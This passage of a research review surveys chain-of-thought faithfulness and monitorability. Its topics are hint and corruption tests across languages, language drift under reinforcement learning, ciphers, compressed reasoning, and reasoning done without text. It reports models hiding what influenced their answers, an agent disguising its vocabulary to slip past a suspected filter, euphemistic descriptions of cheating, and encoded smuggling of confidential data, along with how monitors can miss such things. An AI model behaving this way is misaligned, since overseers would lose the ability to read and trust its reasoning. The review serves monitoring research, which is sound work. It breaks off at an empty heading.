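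In low-resource languages, some answers may also match the hint by chance. Onyame and colleagues found that the complex hint moved fewer answers to C in these languages and more to B and D, neither of which the hint supported. If confusion led the models to choose B or D, it probably led them to choose C in some cases too. When a model chooses C by accident, there is no influence from the hint to disclose in the trace, but a test based only on the final letter could still count the trace as unfaithful.

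### Early commitment

Onyame and colleagues also tracked the probability a model gave each answer letter as it wrote its reasoning. Models often gave the hinted answer a high probability within the first 15% of the text. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the hinted answer, C, usually led almost from the start when the hint was simple. With the complex hint, A could rise first before C overtook it, which suggests that the model had started to solve the question before following the hint.

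This is evidence that the simple hint influenced the model before it had written much of a justification. It doesn't prove that the later reasoning had no effect, because an answer with a high early probability isn't necessarily the final one. Even in runs that ended in A, both A and C could remain probable. A hint that names C may also make that letter more probable simply by putting it in the prompt. Researchers have to change the written reasoning to find out whether it affects the answer.

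### Corrupting the reasoning

Resck and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The questions covered eight subjects, of which four relied mainly on knowledge, such as world religions and clinical knowledge, and four required reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic.

Once a model had answered, the researchers edited its reasoning in one of four ways. They kept only the first third, replaced every character with a dot, swapped one word for its opposite, or paraphrased the first three quarters and let the model finish. They then measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell:

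Δ log p = log z − log z′

Here z is the probability of the original answer given the original reasoning, and z′ is its probability given the edited reasoning. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.33, the log probability drops by log(0.99 / 0.33) = log 3, or about 1.1. A larger drop means the answer depended more on the text.

On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake in the reasoning caused an average drop about 1.2 larger in Yoruba than in English. On reasoning questions, the drop hardly changed with the language's resource level. Resck and colleagues explain the difference with the Reliance Hypothesis, that models rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. On this account, a model that knows a fact in English can ignore a mistake in its reasoning, but if it doesn't know the fact in Yoruba, it has to follow the reasoning. Algebra has to be worked out in any language,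 which would explain why the drop on reasoning questions varied so little.

The share of knowledge answers whose probability fell by more than 0.01 after a one-word mistake rose from 4% in English to 35% in Yoruba. Far fewer answers changed. In world religions, where the trend was steepest, the mistake changed about 2% of answers in English and 10% in Yoruba. When a mistake did lower the probability of a knowledge answer, the drop was not significantly larger in lower-resource languages. Models relied on their reasoning for more answers in these languages, but not more heavily for each one.

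Models were less confident in the languages where they relied more on their reasoning, but low confidence doesn't seem to explain why they were easier to sway. Within each language, their less confident answers were no more sensitive to the mistake than the others. A monitor therefore can't use low confidence to pick out the answers whose reasoning matters most.

The Yoruba figures rest on an unusual subset of the data. Models produced both reasoning and a usable answer for only 35% of questions in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English. The Yoruba share ranged from 4% for Aya to 69% for Qwen. Among these usable responses, accuracy was 67% in English and 31% in Yoruba, and guessing would give 25%. The missing responses might have shown a different pattern.

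A separate model made the "one-word" edits, and only 49% to 67% of them, depending on the language, were single substitutions. Some of the others rewrote or shortened the whole text, mostly in Swahili and Bengali. When Resck and colleagues kept only the single substitutions, reliance on the reasoning still rose for knowledge questions as resource level fell, but the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. Most of the variation in resource level also came from two languages, Swahili and Yoruba. The results support the claim that models rely more on their reasoning for factual questions in these languages, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

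### Wrong numbers in maths problems

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran corruption tests on school maths problems in 11 languages. They began each model's reasoning with a sentence in the language of the question so that the model would continue in that language. They then changed a number in the last sentence of the finished reasoning and checked whether the model gave the wrong number as its answer.

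R1-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, copied the wrong number in 12% of cases in English and 40% to 61% in the other languages. Among those other languages, the rate didn't follow the amount of training text available. It was 59% in Chinese, which has a lot, and 40% in Telugu, which has little. The gap between English and the rest therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat trend that Resck and colleagues found on reasoning questions.

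The pattern also varies between models. R1-Llama-70B copied the wrong number in 24% of cases in English but only 7% in Chinese. Two Qwen3 models rarely copied it in any language. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen the problems during training. If so, they could recall the answers and ignore the damaged reasoning, much as the Reliance Hypothesis predicts.

Copying a number from the last line shows only that the answer depends on that line. To test more of the reasoning, Zhao and colleagues also removed a third of it at a time. Removing the last third reduced R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 26 points in English, 30 in German and 14 in Chinese, so English did not stand out in this test. In Telugu, accuracy rose by 22 points. The end of the Telugu reasoning evidently affected the answers, mostly by making them worse. Corruption tests can thus show that a model uses its reasoning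 even when the reasoning is bad.

### How a hint can work through reasoning that never names it

The hint and corruption results are compatible, as Resck and colleagues point out. Suppose a question includes the line "A professor thinks the answer is C." The model writes a one-sided case for C and lists weaknesses in A, but fails the hint test because it never mentions the professor. If the model chose C because of this argument, removing the argument would change the answer, so the model passes the corruption test.

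Zaman and Srivastava measured this route directly. They generated reasoning for each question with the hint and without it, then mixed the two versions. Let x be the original question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint and c_h the reasoning written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average over the questions:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

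indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in p when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change in p when the reasoning produced by the hint replaces the old reasoning, without the hint itself. If p is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.45 with only the hinted reasoning, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35.

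With the professor hint, the indirect effect, meaning the hint's influence on the answer through the reasoning, was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the researchers had selected reasoning that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a label in the question's metadata that gave away the answer, the direct effect, which bypasses the reasoning, was usually larger, and in those cases the reasoning was closer to a justification added afterwards.

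They also applied a corruption test to traces that had failed the hint test, replacing all the reasoning with three dots. In one setting, this changed the answer in 60% of cases. The study's main weakness is that the model used to judge whether a trace mentioned the hint caught only 31% of the mentions that humans found, so some traces it judged not to mention the hint may have done so. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusion held.

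In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation must include every important cause of the answer (completeness) and that its steps must affect the answer (causal relevance), among other conditions. A hint test mainly measures completeness, and a corruption test mainly measures causal relevance. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

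### What a monitor can learn from each case

The answer's dependence on the reasoning and the reasoning's honesty about the hint can vary separately, which gives four cases.

| Reasoning names the hint | Answer depends on the reasoning | Example | What a monitor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model decodes the hint and submits the result | The answer and its cause |
| No | Yes | The model argues for C without mentioning the professor | Where the answer is heading, but not why |
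| Yes | No | The model rejects the hint, concludes A and submits C | That the answer contradicts the reasoning |
| No | No | The model settles on C and then invents a justification | Little, unless the justification has visible errors |

In the contradictory case, which occurred in tests by Onyame and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B called the hint a nonsense instruction, concluded that the answer was A and then submitted C. They describe this as the hardest failure for a monitor because the reasoning looks faithful. But a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the final answer could catch it by comparing the two letters, with little knowledge of the language.

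Influences that the reasoning never mentions are harder to detect. A monitor could follow the model's argument for answer C and still miss that the model had found the answer in a file it wasn't supposed to open. The monitor would need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or a log of the files it opened.

Running the model again can sometimes reveal a cause that the first transcript left out. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. Repeated attempts made little difference in the small models when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares beside the answer. A developer could rerun the model to investigate a suspicious transcript, but doing this 16 times for every transcript would take a lot of compute.

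What a monitor detects also depends on whether it reads the reasoning or only the final answer. Young used a keyword search and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Those tests were in English, and each additional language would need its own keyword list. If a developer gave the monitor only final answers, because they are shorter or easier to translate, the monitor could miss most of the acknowledgements.

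Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring reasoning may be most informative in low-resource languages, where developers test it least. This holds only if the monitor can read the language. Suppose the reasoning contains evidence of the problem in 80% of bad cases in English and 90% in Yoruba, and the monitor understands that evidence 95% of the time in English and 50% in Yoruba. The monitor could then detect at most 76% of bad cases in English and 45% in Yoruba, and fewer if it misjudged any of the evidence. The study did not test a monitor, so it doesn't show whether a model's greater reliance on its reasoning makes up for the monitor's poorer understanding of the language.

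Its multiple-choice questions also differ greatly from the work of agents that write code or misuse their permissions. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning. If so, multi-step misbehaviour should leave more evidence than copying an answer from a hint. Dhoot and Hao found that complex hints left more evidence than simple ones in English. But Resck and colleagues found that dependence on reasoning didn't generally increase in low-resource languages on multi-step tasks, so their result for factual questions gives little reason to expect an agent's plans to be easier to monitor in Yoruba.

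## Language drift in chains of thought

Language drift is a change during training in the words, languages or grammar of a model's reasoning. A better monitor could learn Amharic or Yoruba, but drift can move reasoning away from any language that people use. In 2025, DeepSeek reported an early case in its model R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error without first studying readable examples. Its reasoning was hard to follow and switched between English and Chinese.

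### Why rewarding the answer leaves the wording free

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including any odd words. Meta saw this when it trained a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer at first, but it could spread later once some attempts containing it had succeeded.

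Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, describe the problem mathematically. If x is the prompt, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the model π gives the correct answer with probability

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

The reward is the average of this probability over all prompts, so the wording of z affects the reward only through the answer. Suppose a model can reason in plain English or in a mix of English and Chinese, and either leads to the correct answer 90% of the time. If it uses English with probability q, its expected reward is 0.9q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9, whatever q is.

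Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average distance between what people would write and what the model writes:

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P_human(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model writes exactly as people do and grows without limit as the model stops producing things that people would write. In the example, suppose people would use English 99% of the time and be right 90% of the time. Drift is then 0 when q is 0.99, 0.64 when q is 0.5 and 4.5 when q is 0.01, but the reward is the same in all three cases.

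Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift in this sense. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples, keeps drift below a fixed bound because the examples don't change.

They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because its definition of drift includes changes in the answers. If people are right 90% of the time and a model is right 99.9% of the time, the model's drift is about 0.37 even if its reasoning reads exactly like theirs. If the model never made the mistakes people make, its drift would be infinite, even if it reasoned in perfect English.

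Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if a model solved problems people can't solve while writing the reasoning people would write, its words could no longer have their usual meaning. That is plausible for such problems, but not for problems that people usually get right. They haven't yet tested the theorem in an experiment, though DeepSeek found that rewarding a model for keeping to one language somewhat reduced its performance.

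### Drift in small experiments

The proofs do not establish how much drift happens in practice. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to what the model already does, which makes drift less likely. Sullivan and Koller therefore expected drift mainly on tasks where the model has to discover new behaviour.

Researchers trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school maths problems, each five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. To measure legibility, they cut off each chain of thought at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the final answer from the text up to that point, without seeing the question.

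Before training, Llama and Gemma could solve hardly any of the problems. Reinforcement learning left their reasoning harder to read than supervised fine-tuning did, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and roughly two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had given an answer. Its reasoning was about equally legible after either kind of training. These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from only three models and one set of problems.

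The separate runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at reading one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, so even a copy of the model trained on the same problems might make a poor monitor. However, the supervised versions had all imitated the same worked solutions, so they should read one another well in any case. Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it is wrong. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples of drift, a Llama model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which could be an ordinary mistake.

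Other researchers tried to produce drift in small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The most effective method was to sample words more randomly during training and reward varied text. Odd words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" then spread through the reasoning while accuracy held steady or rose. Many of the same words appeared in independent runs, so drift isn't always unique to a run. The useful steps remained readable between the odd words, which the model seemed to have learned to ignore.

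The same researchers had less success getting a model to reason in strange text. When they rewarded a model for using exactly 50 tokens, it mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its response to hit the target length. When they rewarded it for writing differently from the original model, it often solved the problem in normal English and then added hundreds of punctuation marks. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models trained for longer might behave differently.

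### Habit, shorthand and hidden content

Some odd wording is only a habit that training reinforced because it happened to appear in successful attempts. It makes more work for the monitor and can set off false alarms, but the monitor can skip it without losing evidence. Mixing languages, as bilingual people often do, can be equally harmless.

Shorthand has a stable meaning that outsiders don't know. A monitor can learn that meaning from a glossary, as long as it doesn't change again in the next round of training. Until the monitor learns it, it may misread the shorthand, especially if the shorthand consists of ordinary words.

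A text carries hidden content if its real message differs from what any normal reading would give. Even an accurate translation would leave that message out. Drift doesn't necessarily involve this kind of concealment, which usually requires some reason to avoid a reader. However, Anthropic reported one case in which agents running its model Claude Mythos 5 decided to disguise their vocabulary because they wrongly believed a keyword filter was checking their reasoning.

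### The odd words in o3

The best-known case of drift is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared the words in o3's reasoning with ordinary web text in a study of scheming. "Overshadow" appeared up to about 60,000 times as often in the reasoning. The model used such odd words more often when it answered graduate-level science questions than when it took tests for scheming, so they weren't a special vocabulary for deception.

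Much of the strange vocabulary in o3's chains of thought looks like habit. One passage reads "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and in another o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. A commenter on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that o3 can't have adopted this style for efficiency, since repeating a word several times wastes tokens. On this view, o3's language drifted because the model wasn't rewarded for writing like a person.

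Other words in o3's reasoning did have a meaning. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in o3's capability training. They became more frequent as training went on, and increasingly referred to whoever might be grading or overseeing the model rather than to something in the task. A word's meaning could therefore change from one version of the model to the next.

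Words like "watchers" are a bigger problem for a monitor than "disclaim disclaim" because they read as fluent English. A monitor might mistake the watchers for characters in the task. OpenAI found such terms difficult to spot and needed extensive manual review. But once the meaning of "watchers" is known, the word is useful evidence that the model is reasoning about oversight.

GPT-5 similarly seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. METR, which tests the abilities of new models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was being tested but attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This may not have been a mistake if the model was using the word in its broader sense. In five of OpenAI's alignment tests, "Redwood" appeared in the reasoning more often than "OpenAI".

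The two kinds of odd wording in o3 may have different causes. OpenAI released some of o3's reasoning from before its safety training, where the repeated nonsense words are far rarer. A researcher on the scheming study concluded that the safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, caused most of the repetition. If so, an upper bound on drift under supervised fine-tuning is of little practical use, because it can still allow plenty of gibberish. The shift in the meaning of "watchers", however, happened earlier, during reinforcement learning.

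### Foreign words and invented notation in later models

Apollo Research also measured how much of the reasoning in GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was in non-Latin scripts. The share was 0.55% of tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report published with the model.

Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for the expected English words. A monitor that reads several languages could follow most of these sentences. The foreign words were also more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so the average probably combines long stretches with almost no foreign words and short stretches with many.

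Counting non-Latin tokens takes little compute and can be done on every transcript, but a low count doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is in normal English. The count misses German and Spanish words, because both languages use Latin letters, and it can't detect a change in the meaning of a word such as "watchers".

Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, shows a different kind of drift. In about 2,900 simulated sessions, a judge model rated its reasoning as clearly less legible than that of three other recent Claude models. Most of the difficult passages were dense, abbreviated or full of jargon, and few were almost completely illegible. In one session, Mythos 5 put the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence while checking whether someone had tampered with its experiment files.

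Anthropic traced the most extreme passages to a few training tasks with very long reasoning. In a card puzzle, the model began in understandable language and gradually moved to a notation of card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skull emojis, with an occasional German "verdammt" ("damn"). By the end of training, this happened in most long attempts at the puzzle. The model usually returned to normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

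Some of the notation looks like shorthand that an informed reader could work out. "K♣→t2" probably means moving the king of clubs to the second column, and the skulls seem to mark dead ends. A monitor would need context about the puzzle, though, and the model might produce different notation for another task.

Mythos 5's reasoning became less legible, but on tests of hidden sabotage the model was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. The two models had about the same rate of unfaithful reasoning.

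### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

The main attempt to measure illegible reasoning across many models had problems in 2026. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave graduate-level science questions to 14 models, 10 of them reasoning models. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. A score of 3 indicated some condensed writing, and text scoring above 5 was becoming difficult to monitor.

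Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes produced illegible text, then switched back to normal language for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 had an average illegibility score of 4.30, and its worst passages mixed chemistry with random words and fragments from several languages. Illegibility was more common on harder questions and towards the end of long chains of thought.

R1 is an open model, so companies other than DeepSeek can host it. Jose used a service that forwards requests to such hosts, and his requests went to Targon. In 2026, another researcher reran his code on R1 hosted by Novita. Both gave the model 100 questions with the answer options removed, three times each. The table compares the rerun with Jose's saved data, whose percentages differ somewhat from those in his paper.

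| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Score of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Fully correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Nothing in the rerun scored above 5, and the researcher found no gibberish in it. On the questions where Jose's samples had averaged 7 or more, R1 was wrong 78% of the time through Targon and 48% of the time through Novita. If the strange text had been a more powerful way of reasoning, the readable version of R1 should have done worse. More likely, Targon was running the model incorrectly. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so nobody can compare the two hosts with an official version.

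Jose found the rerun convincing. He accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper didn't properly support some of its claims. He also said the grader had scored some legible reasoning too high because it was hard to follow.

The finding that R1 often writes gibberish therefore no longer holds. Jose thought his results for QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, were less likely to depend on the host, but he wasn't confident, and the rerun didn't cover them. The evidence about o3, GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos 5 doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the models' developers or from testers working with them. DeepSeek itself also reported the language mixing in R1-Zero.

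A developer who finds gibberish in a transcript should first check whether the model is running properly. A drop in accuracy on familiar questions, as with R1 on Targon, is one sign that it isn't.

The rerun also added to a wider argument about whether reasoning drifts unless developers prevent it. Some researchers think it does, and suspect that the models with readable reasoning were under some pressure to write that way. For instance, Anthropic accidentally let graders see the reasoning during part of the training of several Claude models. Critics of this view reply that o3 is the exception, because many models from other companies, some more capable than o3, write something close to ordinary English. They also object that if unseen pressure can explain every readable model, no evidence could count against the theory.

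Developers rarely disclose what they reward during training, so outsiders can't settle this. But the drift in Mythos 5 weakens the view that Claude models are immune to it. The amount of drift also seems to depend on the task, since the worst appeared in a few kinds of very long problem.

### Testing strange text for meaning

Researchers can test whether a model uses strange text by deleting it. Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it first became illegible and made the model answer from what was left. The number of incorrect answers rose by 36%, which suggests that the model had been using the deleted part.

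But the cut removed everything after that point, including any readable steps. The deleted words may also have helped without meaning anything. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that irrelevant filler tokens raised the accuracy of some models by up to 13 percentage points. Jose himself favoured a similar explanation, that odd words carry no content but have come to trigger the next reasoning step. Replacing only the odd words with the same amount of neutral filler would be a fairer test than cutting the text short.

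If deleting words from a chain of thought doesn't change the answer, the model didn't need them for that answer. The words could still have a meaning, because reasoning often repeats itself and the same point may appear elsewhere in plain English.

Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a version in which another model rewrites the reasoning after every step or every few steps, and the original model continues from the rewritten text. If its performance and behaviour stay the same, it probably wasn't relying on anything illegible. This evidence is stronger when the paraphraser changes the text more thoroughly. If the paraphraser kept the word "watchers", for example, the test would not show whether the model relied on that word.

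If performance falls after paraphrasing, the model may have relied on a private meaning, the paraphraser may have misunderstood the text, or the unfamiliar style may have made the model's reasoning worse. Training the model on paraphrased reasoning can reduce the effect of style. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Anthropic's report on Mythos suggests that current models can handle some kinds of paraphrasing after such training, but it remains unclear how far this extends. Paraphrasing also can't rule out every hidden message, because a model could in principle use the meaning of a normal sentence as a code for something else.

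A third approach is to sample many answers to the same question and see whether those with stranger reasoning are right more or less often. Keeping the question the same is important because hard questions produce both more strange text and more mistakes. Suppose a model answers an easy question 100 times. Ten attempts are illegible, and 90% of both the legible and illegible attempts are correct. It then answers a hard question 100 times. Sixty attempts are illegible, and 30% of both kinds are correct. Pooling the two questions makes illegible attempts look much worse, with 39% correct compared with 72% of legible ones, even though legibility made no difference on either question.

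Jose took 100 samples per question from QwQ and found an average correlation of only 0.061 between legibility and correctness. More legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others. This is evidence against the idea that QwQ had found a language superior to English. It doesn't show that the strange text was useless, because the model might have reasoned equally well in either style.

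The result also affects what the rerun of R1 can prove. The researcher who did the rerun agreed with Jose that strange text might help a model more than stopping early would, but less than readable reasoning would. That would still be a problem for monitoring, because the model would be getting some use out of text the monitor couldn't read.

These tests all measure whether the text affects the answer, but a monitor has to determine whether the text contains evidence of misbehaviour. Deleting a remark about "watchers" might leave the answer unchanged and still remove the only sign that the model was reasoning about who would check its work. To find out what "watchers" meant, OpenAI had to look at how the model used the word in context, and to repeat this for successive versions of the model.

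## Ciphers, compressed notation and reasoning that leaves little text

OpenAI could work out what o3 meant by "watchers" because the surrounding words were ordinary English. Other texts are harder for a monitor to read. It can read a cipher only if it has the key, the rule that turns the text back into ordinary language, and it can read compressed notes only if it knows what the writer already knew. It has nothing to read if the overseen system reasoned inside its network without writing anything down.

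### Noticing a cipher

A monitor can notice a cipher without being able to read it. One simple test is the index of coincidence, the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. If the text has N letters and the i-th letter of the alphabet occurs nᵢ times, the index is

IC = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The chance that two letters picked at random from English text are the same is about 0.067, because a few letters such as E and T are very common. If all 26 letters were equally common, it would be 1/26, or about 0.038.

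Swapping each letter for another, as rot13 does, leaves the index unchanged because the same counts now belong to different letters. "I will read the file again" has 21 letters, including four I's, three each of A, E and L, and eight letters that occur once. Its index is (4 × 3 + 3 × 3 × 2) / (21 × 20) = 30/420, or 0.071. The rot13 version has four V's and three each of N, R and Y, so its index is also 0.071.

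A program can't tell English from a simple substitution cipher by the index of coincidence alone, but it can if it also checks which letters are common. An English-like index in a text full of V's suggests a language written in a simple substitution cipher. An index near 0.038 suggests a more complex cipher, encrypted data or random characters. The test needs a reasonable amount of text. Chance can change the index a lot in 21 letters, but in 500 random letters the index would rarely differ from 0.038 by more than 0.001.

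A detector built around English letter counts could also mistake another language, such as Scottish Gaelic, for a cipher. Gaelic uses only 18 letters, so its index would be about 0.056 even if all of them were equally common. Honest coding agents also handle random-looking text, such as passwords, image data and file fingerprints. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a cipher and 5% of the others contain random-looking strings. A detector that flagged all of these transcripts would raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 transcripts, and only one would be for a cipher.

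A monitor can sometimes catch an encoded message without decoding it, because the encoded text looks out of place in an ordinary document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a test in which models smuggled confidential figures into a document. A monitor that saw only the models' actions caught GPT-6 Astra more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra usually left conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid the figures more subtly.

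### Understanding a cipher

A monitor that flags 95% of enciphered transcripts may be unable to decode any of them. Its recall on harmful transcripts and its false-positive rate on harmless ones would then both be 95%. A developer has to test the monitor on both kinds of transcript to find out whether it can decode them.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, found that language models can understand some enciphered text. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They replaced some tokens in the text with unrelated ones, either by a reversible fixed rule or in a way that nobody could reverse. Six models on four datasets did better with the reversible cipher. Both versions disrupt the text, so the difference suggests the models had worked out some substitutions. The researchers also found evidence of decoding in the models'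 internal activity.

A monitor might therefore react to the content of an encoded message without writing out a translation. But the advantage was small, though it appeared in every comparison, and the cipher changed only some of the tokens. The models were also solving ordinary tasks with examples to learn from. A monitor that finds a short cipher in the middle of a transcript has fewer clues, and has to judge whether the message is harmful as well as what it means.

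### Why reasoning gets shorter

Compressed notation usually has a more mundane origin than a cipher, since reasoning tokens cost money and make users wait. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which is a significant expense for a company handling millions of requests.

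A developer can build this cost into training with a length penalty. A simple version of the reward is

R = C − λL

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and λ is the penalty per token. Suppose λ is 0.00005. Reasoning that takes 1,000 tokens and is right 92% of the time earns an average of 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87. Reasoning that takes 200 tokens and is right 90% of the time earns 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, so training favours it despite the extra mistakes. A reward for correct answers alone is indifferent to wording, as Sullivan and Koller showed. A length penalty pushes the model towards shorter wording, whether or not anyone else can follow it.

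Some of the savings, such as cutting repetition, don't make monitoring harder. Others remove words that the monitor needs but the writer doesn't. Suppose an agent repairing a server writes "same fix, no chk". The agent still has its earlier messages, which show whether "chk" means a file checksum or a permission check. A monitor that sees only this message can't tell a harmless shortcut from a violation. Reading the whole transcript might settle it, but the many extra tokens would use up some of the money the developer saved.

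GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can also carry abbreviations and jargon from its own reasoning or from other agents into its final answers on long tasks, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI advises developers to ask for an answer that makes sense to someone who hasn't followed the work. This helps the person reading the answer, but a monitor still has to interpret the shorthand in the original notes.

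The AI Security Institute tested the legibility of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning before its release. It found the reasoning more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's or GPT-5.5's, though still generally understandable. Phrases with unclear meanings were more common, and the institute expected context to explain some but not all of them. It ran this test on single exchanges, but had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in long tasks, where most agents do their work.

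Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, give more direct evidence that compression can harm monitoring and that developers can undo some of the harm. They took a model whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression and trained it further, rewarding reasoning that was informative about the model's own output. This improved monitorability, both in that model and in two others with different problems, one of which had learned to evade a monitor. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't directly train the model to get favorable ones.

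### Astra's shorter chains of thought

OpenAI examined how shorter reasoning affects monitors when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the test suite by Guan and colleagues, in which a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both models. The score, g-mean², is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would score 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784.

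Monitors that saw only the reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which left out or weakened the evidence and were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed for longer chains of thought and largely closed in three of the test environments.

Comparing reasoning of similar length helps explain why Astra is harder to monitor, but a developer has to monitor the reasoning Astra actually writes. At the same medium effort setting, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, and monitors did worse on Astra in almost every environment.

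In two environments, even Astra's longer reasoning was less revealing. One used health questions with a patient's opinion in the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent argument, much as the reasoning in the hint tests didn't mention the professor.

Wording also affected detection. When a coding task was impossible and Astra cheated, it often described the workaround as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol said more openly that it was bypassing the constraint. At short lengths, monitors therefore caught Astra less reliably than Sol, even when the two wrote similar amounts. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a faithful translation of Astra's description would still reproduce the euphemism.

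Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but the rest came from quirks of the tests and from Astra's conspicuous encoded comments. The improvement didn't make up for the weaker evidence in Astra's reasoning, and monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions still generally did worse on Astra.

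Outside testers may get even less text. OpenAI gives outsiders summaries in place of the full reasoning, but its public interface didn't always supply them during the AI Security Institute's tests. On long cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### What Astra can do without writing

Astra can write less because it can do more in a single pass through its network. The AI Security Institute tested it on competition maths problems with no written reasoning allowed and measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore solved about half of the problems that take people around 31 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

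If the roughly ninefold increase is even partly real, more kinds of misbehaviour could happen without a written plan. OpenAI says it has no plans to offer a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, but the problem can arise without such a setting because Astra sometimes leaves its chain of thought empty.

OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard maths problems while it worked on a programming task. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. However, OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, which is easier than spotting an unknown kind of misbehaviour.

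### Recurrent depth

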